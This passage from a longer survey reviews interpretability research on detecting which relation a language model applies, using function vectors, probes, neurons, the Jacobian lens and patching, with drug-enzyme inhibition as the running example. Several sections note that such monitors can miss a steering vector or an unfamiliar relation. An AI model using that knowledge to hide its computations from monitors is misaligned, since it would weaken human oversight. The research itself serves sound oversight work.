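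On about 50 simple tasks, these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. However, of the 20 heads that mattered most for instructions, only seven in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B were also among the 20 that mattered most for examples.

The heads found with examples were more specialised than those found with instructions. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by taking the heads they had found with one kind of prompt and using their outputs on the other kind. Accuracy usually fell less when they used the outputs of instruction heads on example prompts than in the reverse case. The instruction heads thus seem to play a minor part when the prompt contains examples, while the example heads are less useful for instructions.

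Davidson and colleagues conclude that it will be hard to monitor which task a model has inferred, particularly if someone disguises the task. They also note that there could be a common representation of a kind their method doesn't detect. The concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues might be a candidate, but they were tested only on prompts with examples.

Steering vectors in general have a similar problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared steering vectors made from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions. Each type worked on average but often pushed individual answers the wrong way. Steering worked better when the training examples gave similar directions, which suggests that researchers could check for this similarity before relying on a vector.

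### The same method on 36 models

These vectors can also work in one model and fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks covered antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translations to and from English. A vector counted as successful if it recovered at least 90% of the accuracy the model had with five examples in the prompt.

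With settings close to those of Todd and colleagues, function vectors succeeded in 20% of the combinations of model and task. This rose to 52% when Da Silva and colleagues searched for the best number of heads and the best strength for each combination. Task vectors succeeded in 35%. These figures are generous because they always come from the best layer. Even after the full search, function vectors recovered at least half of the five-example accuracy in only 76% of cases.

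A few heads were not always enough to carry the task, either. For capitals in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures and found no pattern that explained why function vectors work in some models and not others. So if a function vector for "inhibits" has no effect, the model may still represent the relation, perhaps across more heads than the researcher included.

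### Two-way relations and negation

Some failures may come from limits on what a single vector can express. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* conjectures that a task vector acts like one blended example. The argument uses a simplified transformer with one attention layer, which answers a query x by computing Wx. The matrix W is proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢᵀ over the examples, where xᵢ is an example's input and yᵢ its output. If one blended example (x̄, ȳ) replaces them all, W becomes a multiple of ȳx̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so every answer it produces is a multiple of ȳ.

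Now suppose that the task runs in both directions, so that W has to turn x into y and y into x. Since both are outputs of W, they lie on the same line, and y = cx for some number c. Then

x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x,

so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy a vector or reverse it, but can't exchange any other pair.

To test this prediction on Llama-7B, the paper mixed tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A" and "B → b", so the model has to switch the case of whatever letter comes next. The table compares prompting with ten examples to using a task vector.

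| Task | Task vector, forward | Task vector, reverse | Examples, both mixed | Task vector, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 95% | 97% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |

On the mixed letters, the model with the task vector still produced the right letter but guessed its case. The two exceptions fit the theory. Copying a letter (c = 1) worked 98% of the time. Antonyms, which the paper treats as reversal (c = −1), worked 73% of the time, compared with 83% when the model was given examples.

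The experiment is more convincing than the derivation. If the derivation were literally true, the task vector couldn't turn 26 letters into 26 different capitals either, because all the outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line, but it did so with 91% accuracy. Real models evidently contribute more than the simplified formula allows. The results still suggest that a task vector is poor at conveying a rule that depends on the kind of input. It will probably work poorly for prompts that sometimes give a drug and ask which enzyme it inhibits, and sometimes give an enzyme and ask for an inhibitor. Inserting several different task vectors, one at each arrow in a prompt with examples, helped only slightly. With four examples, Llama-13B got 70% of the mixed tasks right with one vector and 73% with several.

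Negation is another weak point. A model that misses the "not" in "Rifampicin does not inhibit CYP3A4" will take the sentence to mean that the drug inhibits the enzyme. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) separated finding the negating word from finding the words it applies to, known as its scope. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". They extracted function vectors and task vectors for both tasks from GPT-J and the 2025 model Qwen3-4B.

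With the vectors and no examples, the models found the negating word in about 80 to 90% of sentences, but its scope in only 0 to 50%, depending on the model and how it had to mark the answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto used only sentences that the model got right with ten examples in the prompt, so a simple lack of ability can't explain the failures. Answer length can't fully explain them either, since the vectors also did badly when the model had to give only the last word of the scope.

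The success with negating words is less impressive than it looks, because a simple baseline heuristic scored 65%, while the two models found them 62% and 64% of the time with ten examples in the prompt. The vector may trigger something as shallow as picking out "not" or "n't". On the other hand, naming a negation's scope is a grammar exercise, and a model that can't do it might still handle "does not inhibit" correctly.

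### Relations the model did not meet in training

If a new drug acts through a mechanism the model hasn't encountered, the vectors for familiar relations may not represent it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied this in small transformers they trained themselves. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of rolls of a loaded die, and the model had to predict the next roll. Three dice accounted for 90% of the training data, and many others shared the remaining 10%.

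On sequences from the familiar dice, the model's hidden states were close to a weighted average of the task vectors for those dice. In a simpler setup with three dice, each die's weight closely matched the probability that the sequence came from that die. For new dice, the model could still predict well if it had trained on enough different ones, but the relevant part of its hidden states was nearly orthogonal to the task vectors.

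Yan and colleagues then removed each part in turn and measured how much of the benefit of reading earlier rolls the model lost. When they removed the directions of the task vectors, the model lost more than the whole benefit on the three main dice, but only 12% of it on new dice. When they removed a small set of other directions, it lost 96% of the benefit on new dice and 4% on the main ones. Removing random directions made little difference, so the orthogonality was not just a side effect of having many dimensions.

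They saw a similar geometry in 12 pretrained language models. The representations of prompts for familiar word tasks approached the task vectors, while those for unnatural variants stayed nearly orthogonal to them. They did not intervene in those models, so it is unclear whether the division is causal there. If it is, a monitor built from known relations could miss an unfamiliar relation even when the model applies it correctly.

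### Heads that drive the answer and heads that represent the relation

Both kinds of vector therefore have a drawback for a researcher who wants to verify that a model used the relation "inhibits". Function vectors come from heads that affect the answer, but the same relation may have a different vector in another prompt. Concept vectors are easier to recognise across prompts, but there is little evidence that the answer normally depends on the heads they come from.

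Opiełka and colleagues checked whether earlier patching had missed the heads behind concept vectors because it stayed within one format. They took head outputs from prompts in one format and inserted them into corrupted prompts in another, for all six combinations in Llama 3.1 70B. In every combination, the five most influential heads included one to four of the top five for function vectors and none of the top five for concept vectors. The test is weak for corrupted multiple-choice prompts, because no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02 in them. But a head's output from a multiple-choice prompt could raise that probability by 0.23 in an open-ended English prompt, so function-vector heads carry some usable information across formats despite the low cosine similarity.

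Concept vectors can also steer a model, which is one reply to the dilemma. In the "salty" example, the concept vector produced a gain of 49 points for "sweet", close to the function vector's 56. However, that prompt already contained examples of antonyms, so the vector only had to make the model favor one of two tasks. In the 2025 experiments, when prompts had no examples, function vectors worked 50% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and concept vectors 14%. In the 70B model, the figures were 58% and 2%. A doctor's question about clarithromycin and simvastatin rarely includes examples of inhibition, so the results without examples are probably the better guide.

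In the "salty" test, Opiełka and colleagues multiplied the vectors by ten before adding them. The result therefore shows that later layers can respond to the direction of a concept vector, but not that they respond to it at its normal size. In the 2025 paper, concept vectors also sometimes represented the right relation when the model's answer was wrong.

Concept-vector heads may still matter in a way these tests miss. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that these heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, or form a backup that the model rarely needs. Patching one head at a time could miss either role if several heads have to act together. A better test would disable the concept-vector heads as a group while the model answers an ordinary question. If the function-vector heads then no longer carried the relation and the answer got worse, a concept vector for "inhibits"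 would be evidence of a step the model uses. If nothing changed until the researcher disabled the function-vector heads as well, the vector would be evidence only of a backup.

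## Triggering an operation is not detecting it

Suppose a researcher has a linear relational embedding and a function vector for "inhibits", and both give the right enzyme for many drugs. When the model advises a doctor against combining clarithromycin and simvastatin, it may have reasoned about the enzyme clarithromycin inhibits, or it may have recalled that the two drugs shouldn't be combined. The embedding and the vector would work equally well in either case, so we can't use their success to determine which happened.

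The map and the vector do different jobs from the one the doctor needs.

| Job | What chooses the relation | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | the researcher, by picking a map | which object the map gives for the subject |
| Triggering | the researcher, by inserting a vector | whether the model can apply the relation |
| Detecting | the model | which relation the model applied |

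Verifying a reasoning step requires detecting the relation. Decoding or triggering it would be enough if success at either implied that we could also detect it, so we will go through that inference one premise at a time.

For decoding, it would run as follows.

1. The map for "inhibits" gives CYP3A4 when applied to the hidden state for clarithromycin.
2. So the hidden state represents the fact that clarithromycin inhibits CYP3A4.
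3. So the model used this fact in its answer.

The second claim doesn't follow if the map only extracts an associated enzyme. Even if the second claim is true, the third doesn't follow, because the attribute lens could often recover London from a model that was about to print Oslo. A simpler problem is that the researcher chose the relation "inhibits". A map for "treats" might give tuberculosis for rifampicin, and a map for "is a kind of" might give "antibiotic". Applying many maps produces a list of things the model could output about the drug, but the list doesn't show which one the model used.

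For triggering, the inference would be:

1. Adding the vector v makes the model apply "inhibits" to new drugs.
2. So when the model applies "inhibits" unprompted, its hidden states contain v or something close to it.
3. So a researcher can detect the relation by looking for v.

The first claim is that if v is present, the model applies the relation. The second is the converse, that if the model applies the relation, v is present, and it needs its own evidence. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that each make a model write code. At most a few of these can resemble whatever the model computes when it writes code without them. Even if the second claim were true, v might also be present when the model represents the relation without applying it, and looking for v would then produce false alarms.

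### Steering where the lens finds no answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, compared what a vector can trigger with what the logit lens can read. Its vectors were simpler than those of Todd and colleagues. Nadaf averaged the last token's hidden state over 15 prompts with examples, subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples, and added the difference to new prompts at whichever layer and strength worked best.

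The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight wordings. Testing the vector from each wording on the other seven gives 56 pairs per task for each model, and 4,032 in total.

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could read the answer but the vector failed to produce it. More often, the vector produced the answer but the lens could not read it. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counts as working if its accuracy is above 10%. The lens counts as finding the answer if the right token is among the top ten at the lens's best layer for more than 10% of prompts. Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without the vector.

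| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens finds no answer | 10 | 1 |

Some of the gaps are very large. For capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%. For the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 96% and 4.7%.

The scoring may explain part of this. The lens scored 5.6% at the last layer, where it is the same as the model's own output, so the model hardly ever ranked the capital's first token among its ten most likely next tokens. When Nadaf applied the lens again after adding the vector, the best score for capitals was still only 7.8%. If those readings also included the last layer, the steered model usually began its answer with some other token, even though Nadaf counted most of its answers as right. A steered answer was right if the capital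 appeared anywhere in up to five new tokens, whereas the lens score considered only the first.

One of the ten cases also misses the study's threshold. The vector for hypernyms (category words, such as "animal" for "dog") worked 8.5% of the time in the base version of Llama and 90.2% of the time in the base version of Gemma. Nadaf concludes that success depends more on how well a model already does the task than on the type of task.

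Nadaf used the lens to look for the answer rather than the name of the relation, which is the main limitation for our purposes. To detect that a model is retrieving a capital, a researcher would look for "capital", not "Paris". Even finding "capital" would prove little in this study, because every wording contains a word that names the task. The ten cases still suggest that someone monitoring a model with the logit lens could fail to notice that a vector is steering it, but they are not evidence that the relation is invisible. Whether the vector goes unnoticed seems to depend on the model. In instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for an object's colour raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%.

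The vectors transferred well between wordings. In the base version of Llama, antonym vectors produced the right answer 73.8% of the time on the wording they came from and 74.4% on the others. The largest drop was for translation into Spanish, from 83.3% to 65.6%. Nadaf's wordings, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?", are all open-ended questions in English. The results are therefore consistent with those of Opiełka and colleagues, who found that function vectors for one relation are similar within one type of question but nearly orthogonal when they come from different types. Nadaf's prompts also name the task, so the vector only has to strengthen an instruction already in the prompt.

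The two studies also measure different things, since similar vectors need not have similar effects. Nadaf found that cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in transfer beyond what the task explained. Vectors can therefore point in different directions and still trigger the same operation. This is convenient for steering but a problem for detection, because the researcher has to know which direction to look for.

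### Probes, and what a probe can score without the model's help

A probe can find information that the logit lens misses, because it doesn't rely on the model's output layer. But a flexible probe may learn the task itself, in which case its success reveals little about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed also training the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. They call the real-task score minus the control-task score selectivity. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels, its score on the real ones is weak evidence about the hidden states.

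Nadaf used this safeguard with a small neural network as the probe. Nadaf trained the probe on 80% of the words in each task and tested it on the rest, again with ten guesses. The control was trained on the same hidden states with the answers shuffled. It couldn't memorise the test words, because they were new, but it could learn which answers were common.

For object colours, the probe's ten guesses included the right colour 82 to 88% of the time in all six models, but the control did at least as well, at 88 to 99%. There are so few common colours that ten guesses cover most of them without any information about the object. Without the control, Nadaf would have reported that the probe could read colours in every model.

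Of the ten cases where steering worked but the lens found nothing, the probe recovered the information in five. The clearest was the first letter of a word in instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe scored 91.2% and its control 34.6%. Nadaf describes the other five as invisible to every decoder tried. But three of those five are object colours, where the control scored so high that the probe had little room to do better. The test was therefore uninformative for those three, and the colours may well be in the hidden states.

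Control tasks don't rule out every shortcut. A probe for CYP3A4 inhibitors that relies on the endings of drug names would beat its control, since shuffling the labels destroys that pattern too. To rule this out, a researcher has to test the probe on a kind of case that it hasn't seen. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, did something similar with mechanisms that specify which action changes which variable, in what context, to what value and after what delay. A probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 0.958 on the original mechanisms, but 0.583 when the delays changed. (Balanced accuracy gives each class equal weight, so guessing between two classes scores 0.5.)

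The score may have dropped because the probe relied on features that happened to accompany the original mechanisms, or because the model's hidden states don't represent the new delays clearly. Either way, the score of 0.958 would have been a bad guide to how the probe performs on a changed mechanism. For enzyme inhibition, the equivalent test would be to train the probe on antifungals and other drugs, but no antibiotics, and then see whether it can tell clarithromycin from rifampicin.

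### Neurons for a relation

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for single neurons that respond to one relation, instead of training a probe. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a multi-layer perceptron computes for each token. Llama 2 7B, the smaller of the paper's two models, has 835,584 neurons.

Liu and colleagues took 12 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' data. For each relation, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly, added four times as many prompts about other relations, and recorded every neuron's output, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. They then ranked the prompts by each neuron's output, giving the highest score to a neuron if all the prompts about that relation came at the top. They kept the 3,000 best neurons for each relation, most of them in the middle layers.

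This tests detection directly, because the score measures how well a neuron's output identifies the relation in a prompt. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model depends on the neurons. They set the outputs of all 3,000 to zero and asked the model about 50 facts whose subjects had not appeared before. Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while disabling 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Disabling the selected neurons reduced accuracy to zero in only one case, the country of a landmark in the 13-billion-parameter model. Disabling more neurons made the model fail on more facts, so a relation seems to be spread across many neurons, with different facts depending on different ones.

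The neurons are less specific than their name suggests. The sets for "father" and "mother" share 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, although the two relations also have many subjects in common. Disabling the neurons for an athlete's sport made both models worse at naming the athlete's position, but disabling the position neurons did not make them worse at naming the sport. Less plausibly connected relations were affected too, as when disabling the neurons for a star's constellation reduced accuracy on a landmark's continent. Sometimes disabling one relation's neurons improved accuracy on another, which Liu and colleagues call interference. In the smaller model, for example, accuracy on people's mothers rose when they disabled the neurons for any of several other relations.

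The more serious problem for our purposes is that every prompt states its relation, as in "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". A neuron that responds to the word "CEO" would score well, even on new companies, because the wording stays the same. Disabling it would also harm the answers, since the model has to read the question. Such a neuron detects which relation the user asked about. When a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, the question does not contain the word "inhibits", so a neuron that responds to that word might stay inactive even if the model reasons about inhibition.

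A researcher could look for neurons that would help with the doctor's question by using prompts that ask only about safety and leave the model to supply the mechanism. But if the neurons for "inhibits" and "induces" overlap as much as those for "father" and "mother", few of them would distinguish the two relations.

### Words the model is disposed to say

The Jacobian lens, which Rohweder and colleagues adapted for their entity lens, does not require the researcher to choose a relation in advance. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced the lens in July 2026 with *A global workspace in language models*. The full paper is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026).

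Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over several subjects of one relation, whereas Gurnee and colleagues average them over ordinary text. For each layer, they compute how a small change in a token's hidden state h changes the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. The mean over 1,000 prompts is a matrix J for that layer. They then pass Jh through the model's normalisation and output layer, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are those that h makes the model more likely to output, now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged.

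When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the hidden state's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated intermediate concept produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time.

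A spider is a bridge entity, though, and we want to find relations. The lens also shows some words for operations. When Sonnet 4.5 silently computed 3² − 2 while copying a sentence, "arithmetic" and "math" appeared in the lens before "nine" and "seven". In a more relevant experiment, the prompt included a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Both strategies were named in the prompt, but only the one that fitted the outcome appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the two strategies' sets of directions reversed the model's choice.

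This is close to what we need for "inhibits" and "induces", because the model selected the operation and the lens showed which one. It is also an easy case, since the prompt spelled out both options.

Other experiments show that the model can use a property while the word for it is missing from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a past-tense passage and asked it to predict the next word. Its prediction respected the tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared at tokens of the same passage. So if "inhibits" is absent from the lens, the model may still be using the relation without being about to name it.

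The word can also appear in the lens without affecting the output. While the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer when the model was asked which language the passage was in or to name a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish after the swap. A researcher who finds "inhibits" in the lens would still have to swap it for "induces" and see whether the advice changes.

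Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives an unordered collection of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how the words are connected. They think it plausible that the model also represents relations and roles that the lens cannot show. For rifampicin, the lens would therefore not show which verb goes with CYP3A4. The basic version of the lens also covers only single tokens, so "CYP3A4" would appear in pieces.

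The lens might instead help show whether the model recalled the forbidden pair or worked it out. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. If removing the directions changed the advice about simvastatin, that would be only weak evidence against simple recall, because the same intervention also considerably reduced accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that mostly require recall.

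### A patch that works by an unused route

Swapping "inhibits" for "induces" would change the hidden state along only two directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) that such patches can change a model's answer but mislead researchers about how the model computes it.

A hidden state with three coordinates is enough to see the problem. Let the state be (1, 0, 1) for an inhibitor and (−1, 0, −1) for an inducer, and let the later layers compute

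output = 2 × (second coordinate) + (third coordinate).

The output is 1 for the inhibitor and −1 for the inducer. All of this difference comes from the third coordinate. The first coordinate also tracks the relation, but the later layers don't use it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero.

Now suppose that a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate altogether. The inhibitor's component along this direction is 1/√2 and the inducer's is −1/√2. Replacing one with the other adds (−1, −1, 0) to the inhibitor's state:

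(1, 0, 1) + (−1, −1, 0) = (0, −1, 1), with output −2 + 1 = −1.

The output is now exactly what it would be for an inducer, because the patch carried the difference between the two drugs from the first coordinate into the second, which the model never uses. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the relation along this direction. Patching either coordinate separately would have changed nothing.

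Wu and colleagues disagree with this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition Makelov's group uses. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's group trained and evaluated its patches.

These objections don't refute the example, which depends only on arithmetic, but the example doesn't show how often real patches behave this way. A researcher who finds a direction that turns "inhibits" into "induces" can check for this by comparing ordinary runs, where the part of the direction that influences the later layers should differ between inhibitors and inducers. In the example, that part is the second coordinate, which is zero for both.

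### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

A patch can also succeed because it carries the answer, or because almost any change of that size would have changed the model's output. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) describes an experiment designed to exclude such explanations. It used three sets of 16 items (the integers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary numbers) and three operations (next item, previous item, and mirror image, which takes the first item to the last).

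For example, Shan ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two prompts, one asking for the number before 3 and one asking for the number after it, and subtracted the "after" hidden state from the "before" one. She then added the difference to the model's hidden state on a prompt asking for the letter after i. The model would normally answer j, but if the difference carries the change from "next" to "previous", its answer should shift towards h.

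Shan shifted every item by five places between the two sets, so 3 is paired with i, which is in position 8 counting from 0. This makes it harder for the patch to succeed by carrying an answer across, because the number before 3 is 2, which corresponds to c, the wrong answer for i. She also computed a separate difference for each item, whereas a function vector would be the same for all items.

The experiment measured how far the patch moved the model's preference from j to h. A score of 1 means the patch moved it as far as asking for the previous letter would. The table shows averages over all 16 items and both directions (numbers to letters and letters to numbers).

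| What Shan added | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Difference for the right operation | 0.55 |
| Difference for a wrong operation, same length | 0.29 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.03 |
| Nothing, or the model's own state | 0 |

A difference taken from the wrong operation had about half the effect of one taken from the right operation, so much of the effect is not specific to "previous". That part might be a general signal that the task has changed. The comparison with random vectors alone would make the effect look more specific than it is. The part specific to the operation was larger from numbers to letters (0.37) than from letters to numbers (0.16).

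Before looking at the data for the final test, Shan fixed a list of 36 candidates, each combining a pair of sets, a change of operation and one of two prompt wordings. A candidate had to pass two rounds, and in each round the model first had to answer enough of the plain questions correctly. Five candidates passed the first round and three passed the second. Only the change from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in the more explicit wording, passed both, with a p-value of 0.007 after correction for the 36 candidates. The same change in the other wording passed only the second round, and the change from "previous" to "next" passed only the first.

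The success is therefore narrow, but it is more credible than a favourable result picked out afterwards because Shan made the list in advance. She kept the list in a private record, not a public registry. She later repeated the successful test on the same data and model with different software and got identical numbers, which makes a programming error less likely. All the results come from two neighbouring layers of one model.

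A similar experiment on drugs could take the difference between "inhibits" and "induces" from one class of drugs and apply it to another. "Is broken down by" would be a good control, since it also links drugs to enzymes. But Shan's prompts tell the model which operation to perform, so even a complete success would show only that a researcher can move a relation from one prompt to another. It would not show whether the model detects the relation when the prompt doesn't state it, as in the doctor's prompt, which only names two drugs.

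## Chaining relations and keeping track of who does what to whom

To verify a reasoning step, a researcher who detects "diltiazem", "simvastatin" and "raises the level of" in a model's hidden states also has to determine which drug the model represents as raising the level of the other. Diltiazem slows the breakdown of simvastatin, so the FDA limits the dose of simvastatin. A model that reversed the two drugs would limit the dose of diltiazem instead.

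The interaction also depends on two facts linked by CYP3A4, and a model that works through the mechanism has to use the result of one when it applies the other.

### Why a sum loses the direction

The simplest way to represent the statement is to give each of its three parts a vector and add them up. Let d = (2, 1) stand for diltiazem, s = (0, 3) for simvastatin and v = (1, 1) for "raises the level of". Then

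d + v + s = (3, 5) = s + v + d.

The sum is the same whichever drug does the raising. Choosing other numbers would not help, because the order of addition never matters.

Zhang and McCoy (2026) argue in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that neural networks avoid this problem by binding each word (the "filler") to its role in the sentence. They combine the filler's vector f with the role's vector r in an outer product, f rᵀ, a matrix of each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the subject's vector goes in the first column and the object's in the second.

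| Statement | Plain sum | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| Diltiazem raises the level of simvastatin | (3, 5) | rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) |
| Simvastatin raises the level of diltiazem | (3, 5) | rows (0, 2) and (3, 1) |

The last column leaves out the verb, which would fill a third role and be the same in both statements. To find the subject, we multiply the matrix by (1, 0), which picks out the first column. This gives (2, 1), the vector for diltiazem, for the true statement and (0, 3), the vector for simvastatin, for the reversed one. Other role vectors work too, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others.

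A hidden state is a vector and not a matrix, so Zhang and McCoy flatten the matrix into a long vector and fit an affine map from it to the hidden state. This amounts to

h = M₁(subject) + M₂(verb) + M₃(object) + c,

with one matrix for each role. The same drug therefore contributes something different to h as a subject than as an object.

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the hidden state at the full stop in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and for more than 90% in three models designed to represent whole sentences. Linear probes also identified the subject and the object separately with high accuracy, which would be impossible if the hidden state were a plain sum.

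But in all these sentences, the subject comes before the verb and the object after it. A model that tracked only word order would fit the formula equally well, yet would misread "simvastatin, whose level diltiazem raises". A test with passive sentences could separate grammatical role from position.

### A grid of facts

A medical record contains many facts about several drugs, so a model reading it has to keep track of more than one subject and object. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied how models do this with short texts about several people or things. For example, a text might say that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai and colleagues number the entities and the relations in the order the text introduces them, so each fact has a cell in a grid.

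| | Relation 1 (comes from) | Relation 2 (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2 (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

They took the hidden state at each city's token in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and predicted the city's two numbers from it using partial least squares regression, which finds the few directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with the numbers. Two to five directions were enough for near-perfect predictions. When they plotted the hidden states along the top two, the cities formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

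To test whether the models use this grid, Dai and colleagues asked them questions that do not name the relation, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to infer from Sean and Perm that the question is about where people live. In one experiment, they moved the hidden state for "Berlin" across the grid. The model's score for Berlin was highest when the state was in Berlin's cell and declined smoothly as it moved away. Disturbing the hidden states along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

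The most relevant experiment changed only the relation. If the example in the question is "Sean to Phoenix", the right answer is Austin. Shifting the hidden state for that "Phoenix" from relation 1 to relation 2 should make the model favour Berlin. Such shifts consistently raised the expected answer's score and lowered the original answer's. In this experiment, the model's own computation determines the relation, and a researcher can read that relation from the hidden states and change it.

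The grid can also show when a model follows the text instead of a stereotype. In one test, the text states that a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, and that the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The method has to identify the CEO from the hidden state at "female". It identified the right person 94% of the time when the text contradicted the stereotype and 95% of the time when the text matched it.

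For our drugs, the main difficulty is that "relation 2" means only "the second relation in this text". A researcher who learned that the model has linked diltiazem to CYP3A4 by relation 2 would still have to establish that relation 2 is "inhibits". The numbering partly reflects meaning, since relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", get similar positions in the grid. But Dai and colleagues did not test opposites such as "inhibits" and "induces", which occur in much the same contexts.

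The directions also vary with the subject matter, and those fitted to one kind of text predicted the numbers in another with mixed success. The predictions improved after the researchers shifted the hidden states by the average difference between the two kinds of text. But they calculated a separate shift for each cell, so the correction uses information about which cell a fact belongs to, which a researcher monitoring an unfamiliar text would not have.

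All the main texts were synthetic, and on real documents the signal appeared only when the passages resembled the ones used for fitting. Dai and colleagues also leave open how a model numbers an entity that changes roles within a text, as a bridge entity does. For example, CYP3A4 is the object of "diltiazem inhibits CYP3A4" and the subject of "CYP3A4 breaks down simvastatin", so the grid doesn't yet explain how a model would connect the two facts.

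### Why two maps do not chain

If each relation is a function from subject to object, we can write a chain of two as r₂(r₁(e)). For example, mother(singer("Superstition")) is Lula, because Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition" and his mother was called Lula. Our drugs fit this notation less well, since CYP3A4 breaks down many medicines. Even if simvastatin were the only one, we would have

breaks down(inhibits(clarithromycin)) = simvastatin,
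breaks down(induces(rifampicin)) = simvastatin.

The two chains give the same result although the drugs have opposite effects, so the model has to pass along both the bridge entity and the drug's effect on the enzyme.

For chains in which the entity is enough, linear relational embeddings seem easy to combine. If we include the scale factor β in the matrices, applying one map after another gives

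W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)s + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a matrix and a constant. In Paccanaro and Hinton's system of relations, this kind of chaining works. Turning the circle of digits by 108 degrees for "+3" and then by 144 degrees for "+4" gives 252 degrees, the same position as −108 degrees, or "−3". That is correct, since adding 7 and subtracting 3 lead to the same digit.

The maps that Hernandez and colleagues took from language models do not chain in this way. Each map takes a middle-layer state and outputs an approximate final-layer state. The two vectors have the same length, so the output of one map can be multiplied by the matrix of the next. But the input to W₂ should be a state that contains facts about CYP3A4, and W₁s + b₁ is a state for printing the beginning of its name. A researcher could decode that name, run the model on it and apply W₂ to the resulting middle-layer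 state, but the researcher would then be doing the chaining instead of the model.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch inside models. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, together with two-step questions. The model saw 5% of the facts only on their own, never in a two-step question. It learned all the facts and eventually answered new two-step questions if the second fact had been used in other two-step questions. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance, even with much longer training.

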